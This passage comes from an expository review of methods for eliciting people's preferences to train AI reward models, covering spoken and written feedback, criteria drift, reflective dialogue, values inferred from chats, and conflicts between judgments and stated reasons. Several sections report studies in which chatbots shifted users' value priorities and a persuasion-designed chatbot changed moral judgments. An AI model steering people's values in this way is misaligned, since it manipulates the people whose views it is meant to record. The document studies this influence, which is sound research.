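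Researchers who collect spoken explanations have to decide whether to use the recording or only a transcript. An ordinary transcript omits the speaker's tone, volume and pace, so "lovely" looks the same whether she means it or is being sarcastic. It may also omit a long pause that would suggest the choice was close. Transcription can also add words. Wurgaft and colleagues had to filter out phrases such as "Thank you", which their software often produced when nobody was speaking.

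Software can extract some of what a transcript loses, but it may not find much. When Landesvatter used it to classify the emotion in 491 recorded answers about political trust, it labelled 408 neutral, 44 angry, 21 happy and 18 sad. People may sound more emotional about a bereavement than about a government, but detecting anger in a voice still wouldn't show which phrase caused it.

### Hearing replies instead of reading them

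Speech can also affect people's judgments when they hear the chatbot's replies instead of reading them. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 pairs of chatbot replies and had some people read them while others listened to a synthetic voice read them. Both groups rated the replies from 1 to 100 and said which one in each pair they preferred. About nine people in each group rated each reply.

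Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same reply in only 53 of the 100 pairs, about what chance would produce. Some of this disagreement was noise, because many pairs were close and two groups of readers would also have disagreed on some of them. But in a statistical test, listening changed preferences by different amounts for different pairs, which is hard to attribute to noise alone.

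When people picked the better of two replies, readers' ratings of the two differed by 42 points on average, compared with 28 for listeners. If developers counted a preference only when the ratings differed by at least 30 points, they would discard more of the listeners' preferences, even though the listeners had said which reply was better.

Longer replies received higher ratings from both groups, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers. In their explanations, readers more often mentioned "detail", while listeners more often mentioned the "user" and "help". Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners pay more attention to whether a reply helps someone, though these word counts can't establish that the stated reasons caused the judgments.

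The voice also mattered. When people picked a winner, listeners and readers differed in how far apart their ratings were. A more expressive voice closed about 61% of that gap, although it differed in other ways too. If a flat voice read out "I'm so sorry about your dad", the woman might dislike the delivery and mark down a message she would happily have sent. Since her friend will read the message, the developers should let her read it too. For a voice assistant that comforts people, they should collect judgments from people who have heard it.

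## Dialogues that help people work out what they value

Whether the woman speaks or types, she can only report a preference she already has. If she has never thought about what a machine-drafted condolence should be like, she will form her preference as she answers. The developers may then learn little from her first score or comment about what she would want after reading a dozen drafts. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that such people need to reflect on examples before a system can learn much from their feedback. They built a system that guides people through this reflection in conversation.

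### Standards that change during judging

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of how professionals check the output of language models, provides evidence that people need examples. Nine professionals received the output of a model that was supposed to pick out named things, such as companies, from 100 tweets. They set criteria, for example that everything the model picked out should be a proper noun, and marked outputs as good or bad.

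Participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues needed criteria to judge a model's outputs, but judging the outputs kept changing their criteria, which the researchers called *criteria drift*. Some participants wanted to add a criterion when they came across a new kind of mistake, though the tool didn't let them do so while they were grading. Two first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another hadn't considered whether the model should be allowed to turn the hashtag "#Nike" into "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

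One person twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, so a consistent set of ratings can hide a change of mind. Requirements written in advance might also fail to capture what the woman wants. She could ask for warmth and brevity but not mention advice, because she hadn't yet read a draft that gave any.

A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), found the same drift but raised a doubt about it. The researchers recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services. Participants wrote criteria for a chatbot's answers to three requests, then revised the criteria after reading three answers to each request.

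Some new criteria corrected mistakes in the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer had recommended them. But people also wrote criteria describing what the answers did well. After reading an answer that began by calling a product a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal. None of the dietitians' initial criteria were about how easy an answer was to understand, but after seeing the answers, they each wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about this.

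Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting, in which people fit their standards too closely to the few examples they saw. Their study can't settle the question because nobody wrote criteria a second time without seeing the answers. Some of the new criteria may have come from having more time to think.

People's scores can also drift while their priorities stay the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and repeated one idea without telling them. The reliability of that idea's overall score was only 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the rounds. A person's score on the 10-point scale had to change by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could be confident that the change wasn't noise.

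Yet the importance participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not detectably change. This fits the view that people build unstable judgments from fairly stable values. But the researchers chose the eight qualities beforehand, so the study couldn't show whether anyone discovered other qualities they valued, as Shankar's participants did.

Zhang and colleagues also used the first round of ratings to tune an AI system that selected ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers corrected for how each person's score for the repeated idea had changed. The system may therefore have appeared to improve because people rated more generously in the second round. The correction is rough, though, because it relies on one idea per person and the average change in that idea's score (0.44 points) was not statistically significant.

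Designers of evaluation tools have started to plan for drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a tool that derives criteria from examples by identifying what outputs with the same score have in common and what separates them from the rest.

### How the dialogue works

Blair and colleagues call their system Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. They tested it with a simple game in which four characters each own an orchard on a small grid. One of them, coloured blue, earns points by picking apples but gets nothing for picking up rubbish. Participants had to teach the system what it would mean for the blue character to behave respectfully. The conversation has five steps:

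1. **Choosing varied examples.** The system sorts a large collection of recorded episodes into groups in which similar things happen. It shows the person the most typical episode from each group, so that a few examples cover a wide range of behaviour.
2. **Collecting critiques.** The person says whether the blue character was respectful in each episode and explains why in a few sentences.
3. **Proposing features.** A language model reads the critiques, guesses what the person is paying attention to and suggests other things they could consider. The person says which of these matter and why. If this changes their view, they can go back and explain the first episodes again.
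4. **Asking about uncertain cases.** The language model uses the conversation so far to judge a second collection of episodes. It then asks the person to explain the one it is least sure about, and can repeat this until it is sure enough about the rest.
5. **Scoring new cases.** The language model reads the whole conversation and a text version of a new episode, then labels the episode respectful or disrespectful. It has become a verbal reward model for that person.

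The system measures uncertainty in step 4 by comparing the probabilities that the language model gives to the two labels:

U = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, U is 0.02 and the system has little reason to ask. If they are 55% and 45%, U is 0.9.

The system might start by showing the woman a formal, a religious, a joking and a very short condolence message. After reading her critiques, it could ask whether advice bothers her. If it still couldn't predict her reaction to a warm message with one piece of advice, it could ask her about that message, and her answer would settle a case that her written comment left open.

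### What the dialogue added

Blair and colleagues ran two studies with people at the University of Waterloo. In the first, 21 people taught the system about respect in the orchard game. In the second, nine people taught it how a self-driving car should choose when it can't avoid killing someone. To save time, each person went through the reflection in step 3 and the questions in step 4 at most once.

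Each participant then labelled 50 more cases. The researchers held out 20 of these labels for testing and used the other 30 to train ordinary neural networks, which were given no explanations. They also tested a verbal reward model that was given a person's explanations but not the reflective part of the conversation.

| | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Driving dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
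| Verbal reward model with dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Verbal reward model with explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on respectful and on disrespectful episodes. Blair and colleagues used it because one label was much more common than the other, and a model that always gives the common label scores only 50% on this measure. The driving figures are ordinary accuracy, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

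Dialogue improved on explanations alone by 9 percentage points for respect (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 points for driving, where the interval was wider (4 to 27) because there were only nine people. Some of the gain may have come from having more of each person's words. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier and longer account of the same studies, reports that the comparison model used only what people had written before the system made its suggestions. A fairer test would have given a second group the same amount of time to keep explaining examples on their own.

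The orchard game shows why it can be worth building a separate model for each person. Participants mentioned 12 features of respectful behaviour. One person cared only about whether the blue character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. Some thought it was fine to enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had done it first. Only one pair of participants used the same set of features, and the network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance.

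In the driving study, individual networks beat the dialogue by 14 points. Blair and colleagues point out that people agreed more about driving. Eight of the nine mentioned minimising deaths, and eight mentioned whether pedestrians were obeying traffic rules. That agreement helps explain why pooling everyone's labels worked, but it doesn't directly help a network trained on one person's labels.

A better explanation is that these networks had an easier task. They received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers that already summarised what was at stake. The networks in the orchard game received only the positions of the characters, apples and rubbish at each moment, so they would have had to learn from 30 labels that, say, picking up rubbish before taking an apple was important to someone. When the researchers gave the individual driving networks pictures instead of the 26 numbers, their accuracy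 fell from 79% to 67%, about the same as the dialogue's.

Conversation therefore seems most useful when nobody knows in advance which features matter, as with "sounds human". Once developers have a good list of features, a few dozen labels may be enough to learn how much weight someone gives each. Labels can also record judgments that people can't explain. One participant said they relied on "first instinct" or "vibes" for three or four of the hardest dilemmas.

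The language model may also have limited how well the dialogue worked. The 2025 paper says the system used GPT-3.5, although the 2024 version says GPT-4 Turbo proposed the features. Both models are very old by now, and a current one would probably learn more from the same conversations. It might also learn more from the explanations alone, so the advantage of dialogue could grow or shrink.

Blair and colleagues emphasise that the dialogue needed only four examples per person in the first study, on respect, and six in the second, on driving. But the respect dialogue took people about 16 minutes on average, while they labelled all 50 episodes in under 14, a rate at which 30 labels would take about eight. The driving dialogue took more than 18 minutes, and 30 labels would have taken about seven. A developer who pays annotators by the hour could buy nearly 60 labels, rather than 30, for the price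 of one respect dialogue, and the studies don't show which would be the better use of the money.

### Inferring values from everyday chats

A system could also infer someone's values from ordinary conversation, without asking about them. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with an AI companion called Day, typically over several weeks. Day's instructions told it to act like a curious friend and didn't mention values. Participants talked about work, family, video games and dinner, and sent an average of about 159 messages each.

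A language model then used each person's chats to answer a standard values survey on their behalf. The survey has 57 questions, three for each of 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and caring for nature. For each question, people rate from 1 to 6 how much a description resembles them. The participants also completed the survey themselves.

The AI gave the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random answers spread evenly across the scale would have matched about 17% of the time and come within one point about 44% of the time. The AI's and the person's rankings of values were moderately correlated, at about 0.58.

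Even these results may overstate the AI's accuracy, because many people give similar answers. On questions about the freedom to develop one's own ideas, the AI came within one point of people's answers 75% of the time, but it scored only 0.01 out of 1 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement. It could have reached 75% by assuming that everyone values independent thought. Its corrected score for humility was higher, at 0.48.

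Yun and colleagues then showed participants two charts of their values without saying which came from the survey and which from the chats. Fifteen of the 20 thought the survey chart represented them better, and five chose the one the AI made from the chats. Some of those five blamed their own survey answers. One had misread several questions, and another said Koreans tend to pick something in the middle.

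The comparison doesn't show which chart was more accurate, since people may prefer the one that matches how they like to see themselves. But the AI's explanations show some clear mistakes. It gave one participant a low score for wanting wealth partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. It also treated subjects that hadn't come up as unimportant to the participant. One man rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6, but the AI gave it a 2 because the conversation had never touched on it.

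In another test, an AI answered questions in each participant's place, using either their chats or their survey scores. Participants rated how much the answers sounded like them. On questions they had written themselves, the answers scored 4.8 out of 6 when the AI used the chats and 4.6 when it used the survey. Weeks of conversation were barely more useful here than 57 ratings, even though the chats also let the AI copy how people wrote. But Day never asked about values, so this is weak evidence about a conversation designed to explore them.

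The man who cared about his country's stability began to doubt himself after reading the AI's reasoning. "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it," he said. He may have realised that his survey answer was only what he felt he ought to say, or a fluent explanation may have led him to dismiss something he valued.

### When the system suggests the values it records

The same problem is stronger in Blair's system because it proposes values during the conversation. In interviews after the orchard game, participants 3, 8, 13, 18 and 20 said that its suggestions had led them to reconsider or revise what they meant by respect. Participants 13 and 18 used the suggestions to narrow their definitions. Participants 3 and 20 thought about respect in ways that hadn't occurred to them. Participant 19 considered the alternatives and kept the original definition.

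Blair and colleagues regard these changes as people refining their values, but a sceptic could say that the values came from the system. Suppose it asks someone whether picking up rubbish is respectful. She hadn't thought about it, but it sounds reasonable, so she agrees. If she then labels the test episodes with rubbish in mind, the system would predict her labels more accurately because it had influenced her.

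The reported accuracy can't rule this out, because participants labelled the test episodes after the conversation. If the suggestions had changed someone's mind, the comparison model would also have been at a disadvantage, because it would have used her old definition to predict judgments based on her new one.

Conversation with an AI can shift people's values even when the AI doesn't propose any. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the chatbots to support people's reasoning without naming values or recommending a decision. A control group read a fixed list of considerations written by AI.

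Participants then completed a version of the survey that Yun and colleagues used. Compared with the control group, people who had chatted gave more priority to personal interests, especially success and power, relative to their duties and ties to others. The shift was modest, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations depending on the chatbot, and nearly disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. People's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how much their priorities shifted, so asking the woman whether she trusted the system wouldn't reveal whether it had influenced her.

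If the developers recorded the woman's judgments straight after a conversation, they could train a chatbot on priorities she would no longer report an hour later. A chatbot's influence can last longer when it is designed to persuade. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot built to change people's moral judgments had effects for two weeks, while neutral chats had none.

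Defenders of dialogue can reply that every way of asking influences the answer. The dietitians in Szymanski's study took ideas from the answers they read, although nobody suggested any criteria to them. If someone with no settled view compares two drafts on her own, the drafts influence her instead. A list of alternatives at least makes the influence visible and lets her reject what is suggested, as participant 19 did.

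The driving study offers some support for this reply. Dialogue improved accuracy even though only one of the nine participants went back to explain the first examples again, compared with seven of the 21 in the orchard game. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection can help people communicate views they already hold. This is plausible because people often recognise a reason more easily than they produce one. But people can change their minds without choosing to repeat a task, and a sample of nine is too small to be conclusive.

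Developers could test for suggestion by having the system ask about some features chosen at random. Everyone would first judge a set of condolence messages without help. The system would then ask one group whether religious language matters and a second group whether length matters, whatever they had said in their critiques. A third group would spend the same time answering open questions such as "Did anything else affect your choice?" All three groups would judge new messages immediately afterwards, and again a few weeks later without the system.

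If the people asked about religious language began to give it more weight than those asked about length, the question itself would have changed their judgments. The later session would show whether the change lasted. The developers would need roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, similar to those Rahman and colleagues found.

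The judgments the person made before the conversation would provide another check, because the system can't have influenced them. If a model that reads the whole dialogue predicts those judgments better than one that reads only the first critiques, the dialogue has probably brought out something that was already guiding her. If it predicts only the later judgments better, she may have learned something about her values or accepted a suggestion. The developers could then tell her that the system had picked the feature at random, and ask whether she still considers it a good reason.

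## Asking the same people in both formats

To compare ratings with written explanations fairly, researchers need both from the same people. If one group rates and another writes, any difference between the results could come from the people instead of the format. Few studies have collected both, and several of those used language models that are now old.

### Learning from choices or writing the rules

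412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Hundreds of organisations could receive each donation, so someone has to weigh a short drive against greater need. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year helping the people involved design an algorithm for this. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each got a model of their own views, and these models ranked the possible recipients. The system then combined the rankings with a Borda count.

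People could let the software learn their model from their judgments or write it themselves, as *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) describes. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) reports that the project learned models for 18 people, using eight features such as travel time, local poverty rates and weeks since an organisation's last donation. Many participants answered as many as 100 pairwise comparisons, and the learned models predicted such choices with roughly 90% accuracy, according to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017).

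That figure is impressive, but the researchers had already listed the features that mattered. It also covers only the models learned from choices, so it doesn't show whether written rules would have done better or worse. Lee and colleagues found that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, but warn that the way people build a model may influence the beliefs they express. Confidence is also weak evidence of accuracy, as Wojtowicz and colleagues found with people's summaries of their taste in films.

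### Naming films or describing a taste

Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) compared the two formats more directly in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*. They asked 153 people to write a short description of the films they liked and then name five, and to do the same for films they disliked. Later, everyone rated 40 films from 1 to 5, including 20 picked at random from popular and less popular titles.

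A language model from Google used the descriptions, the lists of films or both to rank the films each person had rated. The researchers scored the top ten films in each ranking. A film the person had rated 5 earned 4 points, a film rated 4 earned 2, a film rated 3 earned 1, and anything lower earned nothing. Films further down the ranking received less credit. The researchers divided the total by the score of the best possible ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

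| What the ranking used | Score on the 20 random films | Score on films the person had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random order) | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Popularity with other people | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Five films the person liked | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| A description of what the person liked | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The two formats predicted people's ratings equally well, and combining them added little. People typically took 67 seconds to describe what they liked, but 174 seconds to name five films. A second description, written after naming the films, took longer than the first and predicted their ratings no better.

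The test had little chance of separating the formats, so the tie is weak evidence that they work equally well. Ranking the random films by popularity alone scored 0.62. Information about the person added at most 0.03, and each score was uncertain by about that much. People also rated films they hadn't seen, based on a picture and a plot summary, so those ratings record what they expected to like.

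Taste in films is easy to describe, at least roughly. One participant liked comedies because "i feel happy whenever i watch them", and a genre like comedy narrows down films much more than "sounds human" narrows down condolence messages. Sanner and colleagues also designed the study to make the two kinds of answer as consistent as possible, which served their purpose but makes the study poorly suited to finding conflicts between them.

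### Answering questions from a language model

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested more formats but gave each one to different people. Their 388 participants had five minutes to convey which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph. Others responded to GPT-4, which either asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for them to judge. For articles only, two more groups labelled existing examples.

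GPT-4 then estimated the probability that each person would say yes to each new case. The researchers measured how much probability it gave to the person's actual answers, and how quickly this improved during the five minutes. Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs on all three subjects, although the study was too small to establish this for the moral question. For articles, open-ended questions also clearly did better than labelled examples. People generally found answering questions less tiring than writing a paragraph.

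Each format had 20 to 30 people per subject, so some of the differences could reflect who was in each group. The results do fit the evidence that people recognise a reason more easily than they produce one. Li and colleagues found no sign that talking to GPT-4 had shifted people's answers, but they compared groups, which could miss individual changes that cancelled out.

In newer studies by Blair and colleagues and by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the same people gave both kinds of feedback. Again, neither kind was consistently better, because the results varied with the task.

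### How far people agree with themselves

A fair comparison also needs to measure each person's consistency. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues analysed answers from two kidney studies, the first with 19 people and the second with 52. In the second study, people gave their usual answer over 99% of the time when one patient had an obvious claim to the kidney, but only 86 to 88% of the time in three harder cases. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent.

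Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for the inconsistency. In one of the hard cases, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. They were also less consistent when a Bradley-Terry model of their other choices gave the two patients similar scores. This pattern is awkward for developers, because they learn the most about how someone makes trade-offs from close cases.

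The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and measured how often two models picked the same patient. For comparison, they trained models on invented answers that followed a fixed rule perfectly.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88% | 89% |

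Even the fixed rule produced models that disagreed 11 or 12% of the time, because a single session provides too little data to identify a rule precisely. Only the remaining 7 to 9 points of disagreement are evidence that people changed how they decided. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed only about 6 points more than models of different people. The true gap is probably larger, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise.

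In the later study of 404 people, Keswani and colleagues found that the 147 most consistent participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Learning or fatigue could explain this, and the choices look the same either way, so the researchers conclude that developers also need information about people's reasoning.

### Reasons behind the kidney choices

Some of the same researchers had already collected such reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Each person discussed which features of a patient mattered, then chose between two patients in each of three cases and explained each choice aloud.

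Many systems that learn moral preferences assume that people add up points. If each dependant is worth 1 point, a Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person will choose a patient with one dependant over an otherwise identical patient with none 73% of the time. It makes the same prediction for two dependants against one. But one participant cared only whether a patient had any dependants, because they thought the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. For that person, the prediction for two dependants against one should be 50%.

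Ten of the 20 used thresholds of this kind or otherwise departed from simple addition. Some said that dependants mattered only if they were young. One gave more weight to time on the waiting list when patients were otherwise similar. Most liked the idea of giving each feature a weight but could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

These are problems with a simple model of choices. A more flexible model could learn a threshold from choices alone, but it would need the right cases. The six features in the interviews can interact in 15 pairs, and each feature could have its own threshold, so finding the few exceptions that apply to one person would take many choices. With a sentence such as "it doesn't matter how many children they have", developers know which cases to test.

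The interviews can't show how accurate such sentences are. Three choices per person are too few to test a stated rule, and explaining the choices aloud may have influenced them. Four of the 20 people changed an opinion during the interviews. One first said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't matter, but later took them into account as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

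### Combining several kinds of feedback

If each format leaves something out, developers could train a single reward model on all of them. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) did this in *MAVRL* with four kinds of feedback: pairwise choices, ratings, demonstrations of good behaviour, and stops, in which a supervisor interrupts a system that is doing badly.

Their method assumes that one hidden reward, R, lies behind all the feedback. For each format, a formula gives the probability of the recorded answers if a particular R were correct. The method looks for rewards that make all the answers likely together:

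p(R | feedback) ∝ p(R) × p(choices | R) × p(ratings | R) × p(demonstrations | R) × p(stops | R)

The method uses the Bradley-Terry formula for choices. For ratings, it learns a set of cutoffs on the hidden scale. Suppose a condolence message is worth 1 to the woman, and she gives a 6 whenever her noisy impression of a message falls between 0.5 and 2. She then has about a 35% chance of rating it 6. A stricter rater would have higher cutoffs, so the method doesn't need to assume that a 6 means the same to everyone or that the steps between ratings are equal.

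Baur and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid with hazards and landing a spacecraft. They scaled the scores so that 0 matched random behaviour and 100 matched a system trained on the true reward. With all four kinds of feedback, the method scored between 93.5 and 100 on every task, but with a single kind it sometimes scored below 50.

The kinds of feedback complemented each other. On one grid, ratings identified the goal but revealed little about the area around it. Choices covered more of the grid but overvalued places the system often passed through. Stops marked the dangerous areas. But combining them wasn't always best. In the spacecraft task, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, while the full combination scored 93.5.

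The combination also had more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total amount, mixtures matched or beat the best single kind of feedback on the three tasks that involved controlling a moving system. On the grids, using only one informative kind was often better.

Mixing formats also protected against some errors. On the two grids reported in most detail, the combined system kept at least 90% of its normal performance when the choices, ratings or stops were corrupted, but 38 to 50% when the demonstrations were corrupted.

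A program generated all this feedback from one true reward, so the different kinds could disagree only because of noise. Real people's answers in different formats can disagree for other reasons. If a rater's scores penalise something that she says shouldn't matter, a method that infers a single reward from both would tend to reduce the penalty, even though she wants none. The experiments also included no written explanations. To add them, developers would need a formula for how likely someone with particular values is to write a particular comment, which is much harder to specify than the probability of a choice.

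### When a judgment and a reason conflict

Suppose a rater marks down chatbot replies in a regional dialect without realizing she does it. The developers write 20 replies in two versions, one in the dialect and one in standard English, and mix them into her other work. She gives the standard versions 5.6 out of 7 on average and the dialect versions 4.8, and her comments never mention dialect. When they show her the difference, she is dismayed and says dialect shouldn't count.

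Her ratings reflect an influence on her judgment that she does not endorse as a value. A reward model that copies this influence will predict her future ratings better, so it would score higher on held-out judgments even though she objects to it. The developers could instead train the reward model to give both versions of a reply the same score, and they should accept that it would then predict her ratings less accurately.

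However, they should first ask what the dialect meant to her. She might think a chatbot sounds mocking when it imitates the way someone talks. She could endorse that reason, which would apply to imitation but not to dialect in general. She might also reject the influence only because she doesn't want to seem prejudiced. Asking again later, in private, would give her a better chance to answer honestly.

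Similarly, Keswani and colleagues report that some participants in the kidney interviews worried about their own biases, such as favouring patients with dependants because they were parents themselves, and hoped that an AI system could be more objective. A model trained only on these participants' choices would learn the preference but not that they had doubts about it.

In other cases, the mistake is in the stated reason. One participant in a study by Li and colleagues wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted an address ending in ".edu". The participant had probably forgotten about universities. A system that followed the written rule would reject addresses this person wanted to allow. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's written instructions than with no information about those people, although Li and colleagues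 say this could be noise.

So developers have to settle these conflicts by asking the person, rather than by always trusting the same format. The answer determines what they should change.

| What the person says about the conflict | What the developers should do |
|---|---|
| "That shouldn't have affected me" | Stop the reward model from using that influence |
| "My rule was too broad" | Keep the judgment and rewrite the rule |
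| "I picked the wrong one" | Correct the judgment but keep a record of the original |
| "I still prefer it, but I can't say why" | Keep the judgment and treat the explanation as incomplete |

The last answer matters most for tacit values. If developers required a stated reason for every judgment, they would remove the preferences that people can't put into words.

### Judging first and explaining afterwards

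The woman with the condolence messages could give both kinds of feedback in the following way. The numbers and answers are invented.

1. She chooses between messages in 60 pairs without giving reasons. The developers have written them so that advice, length and stock phrases don't always occur together. They set 20 pairs aside for testing and show her those twice, with the order of the messages reversed, which makes 80 choices in all.
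2. She looks again at some of the other 40 pairs and explains her choices. She writes: "Nobody wants advice two days after a death. No greeting-card phrases. I like it when someone offers to do something."
3. A verbal reward model reads her explanation and predicts her choices in the 20 test pairs. The developers compare its predictions with those of the same language model without her explanation, and with those of a reward model trained on her other 40 choices.
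4. They show her the test pairs in which her explanation pointed to one message and she chose the other. She says whether she stands by the choice, the explanation, both or neither.
5. They revise the explanation and the reward model, then test both on new pairs a month later.

Suppose she gives the same answer both times in 17 of the 20 test pairs, and the developers set the other three aside as close calls. The language model predicts 13 of the 17 answers correctly with her explanation and 11 without it, and the model trained on her choices also predicts 13. Seventeen pairs are far too few to show which format captures her values better, because 13 out of 17 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 50 to 93%. To compare the formats, the developers would need to repeat this with many people.

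The four wrong predictions are still useful. In one pair, she had chosen a message that said, "Eat something today, even if it's only toast." This is advice, but she stands by her choice and narrows her rule to cover only advice about how to grieve. In two others, she had turned down a message that said "your da" instead of "your dad". She is embarrassed and says the difference shouldn't matter. In the fourth, she still prefers the message she chose and can't explain why, so the developers keep her choice and leave the explanation as it is.

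They should mix these four pairs with some in which her choice and explanation agree, and ask the same question about all of them. Otherwise she may realise that she contradicted herself on every pair, and change her answers just to be consistent. The extra pairs would also show how often she changes her mind when there is no conflict.

The final test needs separate scores for how well the revised model predicts her immediate choices and how well it predicts the choices she stands by after reviewing them. If she still reacts against "your da" a month later, removing that influence from the model will lower the first score but should raise the second.

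Researchers have tested parts of this procedure separately.

| Step | Closest evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before explaining | Wilson and colleagues found that giving reasons first changed which posters students chose | Whether the same happens with feedback on chatbot replies |
| Explain afterwards | Morris and colleagues found that people's reports closely matched the weights behind their earlier choices of homes | Whether people do as well without a list of features |
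| Predict held-out judgments | Sanner and colleagues predicted film ratings from written descriptions | Whether explanations work for qualities that are harder to name |
| Return the disagreements | Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct a system's conclusions about them | Whether people resolve conflicts in a way they will still accept later |
| Test again later | Keswani and colleagues repeated the same kidney choices over several sessions | Whether a revised explanation predicts later choices better |

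None of these studies took the same people through every step. The fourth step has the least support. Keswani and colleagues suggest telling people when their answers are inconsistent, but didn't test this. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked gamblers to reconsider their reversals, some changed an answer only under pressure.

Asking people to review their conflicting answers also takes time they could spend on more choices. To test whether the review is worthwhile, developers could randomly assign people to review their conflicts or spend the same number of minutes judging additional pairs. A month later, everyone would judge new messages and then review those judgments. If models built from the first group's answers predicted the reviewed judgments no better than models built from the second group's, developers would do better to collect more choices.
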